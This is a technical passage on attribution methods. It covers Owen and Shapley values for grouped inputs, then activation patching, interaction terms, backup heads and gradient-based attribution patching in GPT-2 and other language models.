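Some inputs belong together, such as the unemployment rate and house prices within one economic scenario. The Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, uses only the orders in which the members of each group change one after another. The groups can come in any order, as can the members within each group, and all these orders have equal weight.

Suppose the firm in the purchase example groups the amount and the price because its own departments control them. The exchange rate then can't come between them, which leaves four of the six orders. The amount's credits in these orders are 1, 12, 1.5 and 18, which average 8.125. The price gets 61.875 and the rate gets 16.

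The terms for one or two factors are divided as before, and only the division of the three-way term of 5.5 changes. The Owen value splits an interaction term equally among the groups involved, then splits each group's share equally among its inputs in that interaction. The rate therefore gets 2.75, and the amount and the price get 1.375 each.

The group's total would also be 70 if the amount and the price were a single input. Mei and Lin value this consistency because it lets a bank report credits for the loan file, the scenario and the models, and then divide each credit further without changing the totals. For example, the bank can divide the models' credit among the models for default, prepayment and loss on default.

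Grouping also reduces the number of runs. With m groups, and k_g inputs in group g, the number of corners on the permitted walks is

2ᵐ + 2ᵐ⁻¹ × Σ (2^(k_g) − 2).

The first part is the number of corners where every group has changed completely or not at all, and the second is the number where exactly one group has changed in part. Ten inputs in five pairs need 190 runs beyond the endpoints instead of 1,022, and 25 inputs in five groups of five need 2,430 instead of about 33.6 million. The purchase example is too small for grouping to save any runs, because its four permitted orders still pass through all eight corners.

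This is cheaper because it answers a slightly different question. Sampling estimates the Shapley value with some error, while the Owen value is exact but generally has a different value for each input. The choice of groups therefore needs its own justification:

| Factors grouped | Amount | Price | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 |
| amount and price | 8.125 | 61.875 | 16 |
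| amount and rate | 8.125 | 63.25 | 14.625 |
| price and rate | 9.5 | 61.875 | 14.625 |

In each grouping, the factor left on its own gets more because it receives half of the three-way term. It would get less if that term were negative. The differences are small here, but they would grow with the interaction, and a department could argue for whichever grouping favours it. Mei and Lin say the groups should reflect real relationships among the inputs and that a bank should define them before looking at the results.

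Mei and Lin also suggest grouping as a remedy for hybrids that can't run, but it avoids only those in which two groups are both partly changed. If a new model can't read the old data, placing the model and the data in one group still allows orders that change the model first. Only merging them into a single input, or forbidding those orders, removes the problem.

### Choosing what counts as an input

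All of these methods take the list of inputs as given, but the choice of inputs can matter more than their order. In Sun and Sundararajan's advertising example, spending rose from $101 to $400. The attribution to price per click was about −$2,397 when the inputs were total clicks and average price, but $150.50 when search ads and other ads were treated separately.

The size of the negative credit comes from one hybrid. At the baseline, half of the 200 clicks are on search ads, so the average price is 50.5 cents. The hybrid combines this price with the final total of 10,100 clicks, which gives spending of $5,100.50, as if about 5,050 people had clicked on search ads, when 100 did in each period. Moving from this hybrid to the final average price lowers spending by $4,700.50, and half of that drop counts toward the price's average credit.

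Treating the mix of ads as an input of its own gives yet another answer. Suppose the three inputs are the total number of clicks, the share of clicks on search ads, and the price level, which doubles for both kinds of ad. The Shapley values are then:

| Inputs | Credit to prices | Credit to clicks | Credit to the mix | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total clicks and average price | −$2,397 | $2,696 | | $299 |
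| Total clicks, mix and price level | $951 | $3,496 | −$4,148 | $299 |
| Each kind of ad separately | $150.50 | $148.50 | | $299 |

Every row averages over all orders with equal weight and accounts for the whole increase. Sun and Sundararajan conclude that adding up attributions, as in the last row, is more meaningful here than attributing changes in totals and averages. Doubling both prices at the baseline would have added $101, and undoing the increase in the final period would have saved $200. The last row's credit of $150.50 is halfway between these amounts, which is another argument for it. The $951 is far outside this range because it includes the effect of doubling prices when thousands of imaginary people click on search ads.

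A bank faces a similar choice when its lending shifts between safer and riskier borrowers. If it uses total lending and the average default rate as inputs, a shift towards safer borrowers could make the default model's predictions appear to have fallen even if they rose for every type of borrower. The companion paper avoids this by calculating the loss on each loan before adding the losses together. That works for comparing predictions with outcomes on the same loans, but between two annual runs many loans are repaid and new ones are made. The bank therefore still has to decide whether to compare individual loans, types of borrower or the whole portfolio.

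## Attention heads in GPT-2: patching first or patching last

The choice of order also matters when the variables are parts of the model itself. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each, 144 in total, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Researchers use activation patching to find out which heads produce a behaviour. They run the model on a clean prompt that brings out the behaviour and a corrupted one that doesn't, then replace a head's output in one run with its output from the other. A standard test is indirect object identification, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one.

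Patching a head can mean denoising, which inserts the head's clean output into the run on the corrupted prompt, or noising, which inserts its corrupted output into the run on the clean prompt. Researchers have often treated the two as interchangeable ways to measure a head's importance, with noising as the default.

### One head and the rest of the model

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two patching directions measure different quantities. The result can be drawn on a square whose two variables are one head, M, and the rest of the model. Here a is the clean prompt and a′ is the corrupted prompt, used as the baseline.

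| Head's output | Prompt for the rest of the model | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| corrupted | corrupted | Y(a′) |
| clean | corrupted | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| corrupted | clean | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| clean | clean | Y(a) |

Each direction gives the head's marginal contribution along a different side of the square:

- Denoising switches the head first and gives the pure indirect effect, PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).
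- Noising switches the head last and gives the natural indirect effect, NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).

The gap between them is the interaction term,

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

These names can confuse readers who know the statistical literature, where some use "natural indirect effect" for the quantity called PIE here. During patching, components in later layers recompute their outputs using the patched head's new output, so they can amplify the change or offset it.

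Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt had the same wording as its clean partner but new names, none of them repeated. One head, L9H9 (head 9 of layer 9), raises the logit difference by 2.575 when it switches first and by only 0.294 when it switches last, so its interaction term is −2.281. It ranks first under denoising and twelfth under noising.

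### Which heads each score misses

Wang and colleagues had already described the roles of many of these heads in 2023, as part of a circuit of 26 heads that handles the task. They identified the circuit partly by removing whole groups of heads at once. *Name movers* such as L9H9 copy the correct name to the output. *Backup name movers* include heads that take over when the name movers are removed. *Duplicate-token*, *previous-token* and *induction* heads detect that a name has occurred before and pass on its position. *S-inhibition* heads use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. *Negative name movers* push the output towards the wrong name.

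The table shows one or two heads of most kinds. Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't report the averages, which follow from the paper's figures by simple arithmetic.

| Head | Role | Switched first (PIE) | Switched last (NIE) | Interaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1.43 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 0.31 |
| L10H10 | backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 | 0.30 |
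| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 | 0.60 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 | 0.55 |
| L4H11 | previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.23 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 | −1.43 |

Noising undervalues heads that the rest of the model can compensate for. Four of the backup heads, which behave much like name movers, rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. The name mover L9H6 ranks 2nd by PIE but 142nd by NIE, because removing it from an otherwise clean run slightly improves the answer.

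Denoising misses heads that matter only in combination with others. The nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads all rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, L5H5, ranks that high by PIE, at 19th. Inserting the clean output of an induction head into a corrupted run has almost no effect, because the head's contribution depends on what other heads are doing.

The two patterns resemble the OR model, where an input gets its credit by changing first, and the AND model, where it gets its credit by changing last. The average gives every head some credit for both kinds of contribution, but it also makes different heads look alike. L9H6 and L10H10 both average about 0.3, although L9H6 helps a lot in one setting and hurts in the other, while L10H10 helps moderately in both.

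All these numbers are also means over prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, PIE varies so much between prompt pairs that its standard deviation exceeds the absolute value of its mean. With 1,000 pairs the means are still precise, but they may poorly predict what a head does on a particular prompt.

### When first and last agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive what determines the size of the interaction. Each component of GPT-2 adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which carries information past any single head. Let δ_M be the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses the head. If H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the square that these two changes span, then

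INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, and |INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature on the square).

This is the earlier area result for two paths, applied to lists of numbers instead of single numbers. Noising and denoising correspond to the two paths along the edges of the square, which together enclose the whole square. The interaction is zero if the change of prompt doesn't affect the head, if it doesn't affect the bypass, or if the two effects simply add. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched outputs of six heads from clean to corrupted, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

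The bound explains why some studies saw little difference between the two directions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads by each score and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order:

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | the two names swapped | 0.919 |
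| Gender bias | one pronoun or similar | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (completing a range of years) | a different starting year | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | new names, none repeated | 0.509 |

Agreement on the last two tasks was even lower in some larger models. The correlation was 0.15 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL.

Choosing similar prompts makes the order matter less, but as with any baseline, the scores give no credit to what the two inputs have in common. When the names are merely swapped, both prompts contain a repeated name, so patching barely tests the heads that detect repetition. The noising score then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second when the other corrupted prompts are used.

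Small test models can also be misleading. Researchers check circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, where they know the right answer. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component or prompt pair. The compiler stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so effects are usually additive. A method can therefore do well on these programs without being tested on the interactions that separate the two scores in GPT-2.

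### The circuit against the other heads

The effect of order is easiest to see with two groups, the 26 heads of the circuit and the remaining 118. In this experiment, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran every ablation on the clean prompt, replacing the heads' outputs with corrupted ones. Ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. Ablating all the heads also lowered it less than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs.

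We start with all heads ablated as the baseline, then restore the circuit and the other heads one group at a time. If we restore the circuit first, it adds 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24, and the other heads then add 1.44. If we restore the other heads first, they add 3.68 − 4.75 = −1.07, and the circuit then adds 4.75.

| Order of restoring | Circuit | Other heads | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 2.24 | 1.44 | 3.68 |
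| Other heads first | 4.75 | −1.07 | 3.68 |
| Average | about 3.5 | about 0.2 | 3.68 |

Every row except the average comes from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, and the average is calculated from their figures. It satisfies completeness and is the Shapley value for these two groups. The other 118 heads help by 1.44 when the circuit is working and push the model towards the wrong name by 1.07 when it isn't, but their average credit of 0.2 suggests that they hardly matter. Researchers need the 1.44 figure to decide whether to remove these heads and the 1.07 figure to study what the model does without its circuit.

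### From two groups to 144 heads

The average of a single head's PIE and NIE is not its Shapley value over all 144 heads, because the Shapley value gives equal weight to each of the head's 144 possible positions in an order, while the average uses only the first and the last. For the purchase cost, averaging each factor's first and last contributions gives a total of 88.75 instead of 86. Averaging gives every variable in an interaction half of the term, so the total counts a two-way term once, a three-way term one and a half times, and a term involving ten heads five times.

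The two scores also belong to different cubes. Denoising starts from a model that runs entirely on the corrupted prompt. When the heads are the only variables and the prompt stays clean, as in the group experiment, switching a head first restores it while the other 143 heads stay ablated, and the effect generally differs from the head's PIE.

The full calculation would need about 2 × 10⁴³ corners, so studies that compute Shapley values for parts of a model sample orders, choose larger parts or leave out some of the interactions. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) gives each head a gate that can be open or closed and defines the head's Shapley value by the performance gained from opening its gate. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) uses the same definition but samples orders, and stops sampling a head once the sign of its value is clear. To save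 time, it also stops removing heads in each order when fewer than half remain. This leaves out the corners where most heads are missing, so the result gives more weight to what a head adds when most of the others are already present.

Dividing a model into larger parts leaves fewer corners. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) treats each of 32 layers as one player and calculates that exact values would take 32 × 2³² evaluations. Storing the outputs would reduce this to 2³², which is still more than four billion. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) instead divides the importance of a single head among its query, key and value channels, which determine what the head looks for, what it matches and what it copies. Three players have only eight corners, so the division is exact.

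Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated Shapley values for the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a model that sends each piece of text to a few of these specialized subnetworks per layer. One expert in the first layer had a very high value on all their tasks. Removing it cut average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing one of the most valuable. The ranking therefore helped identify experts the model can do without. It couldn't show which of them replace each other, because an expert with a low Shapley value may never matter or may matter only when another is missing.

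*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) calculates a Shapley value for each head by adding the head's own term to half of its interaction with every other head, ignoring interactions among three or more heads. It builds these terms from the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, which measures how varied the patterns are, so the values don't divide a change in the model's output among the heads.

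### Searching for backups

To find heads that replace others, two well-chosen corners can be more useful than an average over all orders. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a set of heads already known to matter. It measures how much removing another head changes the output, first with the known set in place and then without it, and ranks heads by how much this effect grows. A head that becomes active only when the known set is removed has little effect in the first case and a large one in the second. The paper proves that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of its interactions of every order with the known set, so the method doesn't need to compute them separately.

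Gong and colleagues tested this on the three name movers. Removing all three changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because the backups compensate. They checked how often each method ranks one of the eight known backups above another candidate head. Their method did so in 94% of comparisons, against 58% for EAP-IG, a gradient method that uses only the intact model. Guessing would give 50%. To check whether any damage of this size would have the same effect, they also removed 16 other sets of three heads that harmed the model about as much. Their method's average across those sets fell to 40%.

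The method requires someone to know the first set of heads already. The test also favours it somewhat, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their direct effect after removing the name movers, and the method repeats this removal. A measure closer to the original procedure reached 97%.

Some heads labeled "backup" behave differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups most like name movers have about the same noising effect whether or not the name movers are ablated, so their negative interaction with the rest of the model must come from something else. L10H2 behaves more like a backup, since its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated. L11H2 changes from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (0.24). A head's single interaction term therefore shows that its contribution depends on context, but identifying the other heads responsible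 takes further tests.

The same dependence occurs outside attention, in GPT-2's MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately. In the greater-than task, ablating the layer 1 block lowers the output by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 block lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, because each block partly compensates when only the other is ablated.

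*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, averages over sets of heads instead of orders. It also holds some later components at their values in the unpatched run so that they can't compensate. Noising each group as a whole gives the backups a score of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. With later components held fixed, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which agrees better with their roles in the intact model.

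One version of the method samples equal-sized sets of heads and scores each head by subtracting the average effect of the sets without it from the average effect of the sets with it. The October paper notes that a head with no causal role may not score zero, because a set without it contains one more of the other heads. If every other head had an effect of 1, this head would score −1. The Shapley value avoids this error by comparing the same set with and without the head. The error doesn't matter if only the ranking of heads is used.

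For larger models, a second version learns which sets do the most damage when patched together. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, its circuits were only slightly better than those from exact noising of single heads. With one fixed setting per model, the learned version scored 0.65 and exact noising scored 0.64 on a 0-to-1 scale for how much removing a small circuit hurts the task. The gain in speed was clearer, since training on the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model, took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 for exact noising. Holding all the eligible later components fixed made the results worse on GPT-2 and Llama, so a correction that gives sensible scores for the name movers doesn't necessarily lead to better circuits.

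### Reporting the interaction

The June paper argues against solving the problem by always denoising, which leaves out the interaction term that noising includes. The induction and duplicate-token heads contribute almost entirely through interactions, so leaving out the term would remove them from the circuit. Using more similar prompts hides the same heads. Fully separating a component's own role from its interactions would require searching over combinations of components, which is impossible for large models.

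Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction as a separate result. Its sign and size show where a ranking depends on the direction of patching, and which heads are worth testing together. This is close to the view that powder and water jointly make the coffee, and it is persuasive here because the aim is usually to understand a mechanism, not to divide credit among its parts. Measuring the interaction is also practical. It takes two runs on the unpatched prompts, which are shared across all heads, plus two runs for each head. The 144 heads therefore take 290 runs per prompt pair, about twice as many as noising alone.

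Interpreting the numbers is less certain than calculating them. In the indirect-object circuit, heads with the same role mostly have interactions of the same sign, but researchers already knew the roles. Vaidyanathan and colleagues caution that when many components share a function, their interactions may mix several relationships and be hard to interpret. Even in GPT-2, interactions are positive both for induction heads, which help, and for negative name movers, which do harm.

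### Gradient shortcuts

Exact patching needs a separate run for each head, which becomes expensive in large models. Attribution patching replaces these runs with one gradient calculation. If patching changes a head's output from h to h + δ, the method estimates the effect as the gradient at h times δ, just like the derivatives at a single point in the purchase example. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error this causes and add the next term of the Taylor series:

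corrected estimate = ∇Y · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the head's output. A program can compute the extra term with one more backward pass, without building the whole matrix. The remaining error is at most proportional to the cube of the size of δ.

If δ is large, applying the correction in K smaller steps reduces the error bound by a factor of K². For example, the function x³ rises by 7 as x goes from 1 to 2. The gradient alone gives 3, one corrected step gives 6, and two give 6.75. Doubling the number of steps cuts the error from 1 to 0.25.

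Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with exact patching. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
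| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works very well in the first two cases. In Pythia-410M, the change in the heads' outputs is so large that a single corrected step overshoots and more than doubles the error. On factual recall, even five steps leave most of the error, so a researcher would still have to check the important components by exact patching.

The size of the second term relative to the first also serves as a warning score for inaccurate estimates. In GPT-2, the previous-token head L4H11 ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The warning score flags this head, and the correction moves it up to 12th. Correcting only the flagged components in GPT-2's indirect-object task gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. The score raises many false alarms. On Pythia-410M,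 the recommended threshold caught 89% of the badly wrong estimates, but only 36% of the components it flagged were badly wrong.

EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, uses the straight path instead. It scores the connections between components. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, give its formula as

score = (c − c′) · (1/m) Σ ∇Y at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), for k = 1, …, m.

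Here c and c′ are the connection's values in the clean and corrupted runs, and z and z′ are the embeddings of the two prompts. The method averages gradients along a straight line, as integrated gradients does, but moves the whole prompt along that line from corrupted to clean. All connections share the same m points, so the compute needed doesn't grow with the number of connections. The older method EAP is the special case m = 1.

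Unlike integrated gradients for inputs, this method may not satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions may not sum to the total change in the output. The value a connection carries generally doesn't change at a steady rate as the prompt moves along the line, so multiplying the average gradient by the total change is only an approximation. Components also act through each other, which can cause double counting. If one head affects the output only through a second head, and everything is linear, each gets credit for the whole change, and the total is twice what it should be. Averaging over the orders in which the two heads can be restored would give each of them half.

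Zhang and Wang's comparison uses a different version, which moves one head's output along a straight line while the prompt stays fixed. With enough points, this reproduces exact patching of that head, because it adds up derivatives along a single edge of the cube. They estimate that this version would take about 25 days of GPU time per task for models with eight billion parameters or more, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 hours for one corrected step.

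More accurate scores for single components don't show what happens when several change together. Zhang and Wang point out that patching two components jointly adds a term with the mixed second derivatives between them, and that the number of calculations needed to measure this term for all pairs grows with the square of the number of components. Wu and Barez ran into the same limit when looking for the connections behind a model's answer to a single question. In GPT-2, circuits of 1,000 connections chosen by EAP-IG recovered less than half of the model's performance on average. On harder questions with a Llama model, using more points on the line didn't help. They blame noisy gradients and the neglect of combined effects.

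The choice of shortcut can also change the circuit a lot. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total credit from layer to layer. Across five models and six tasks, the two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56%.
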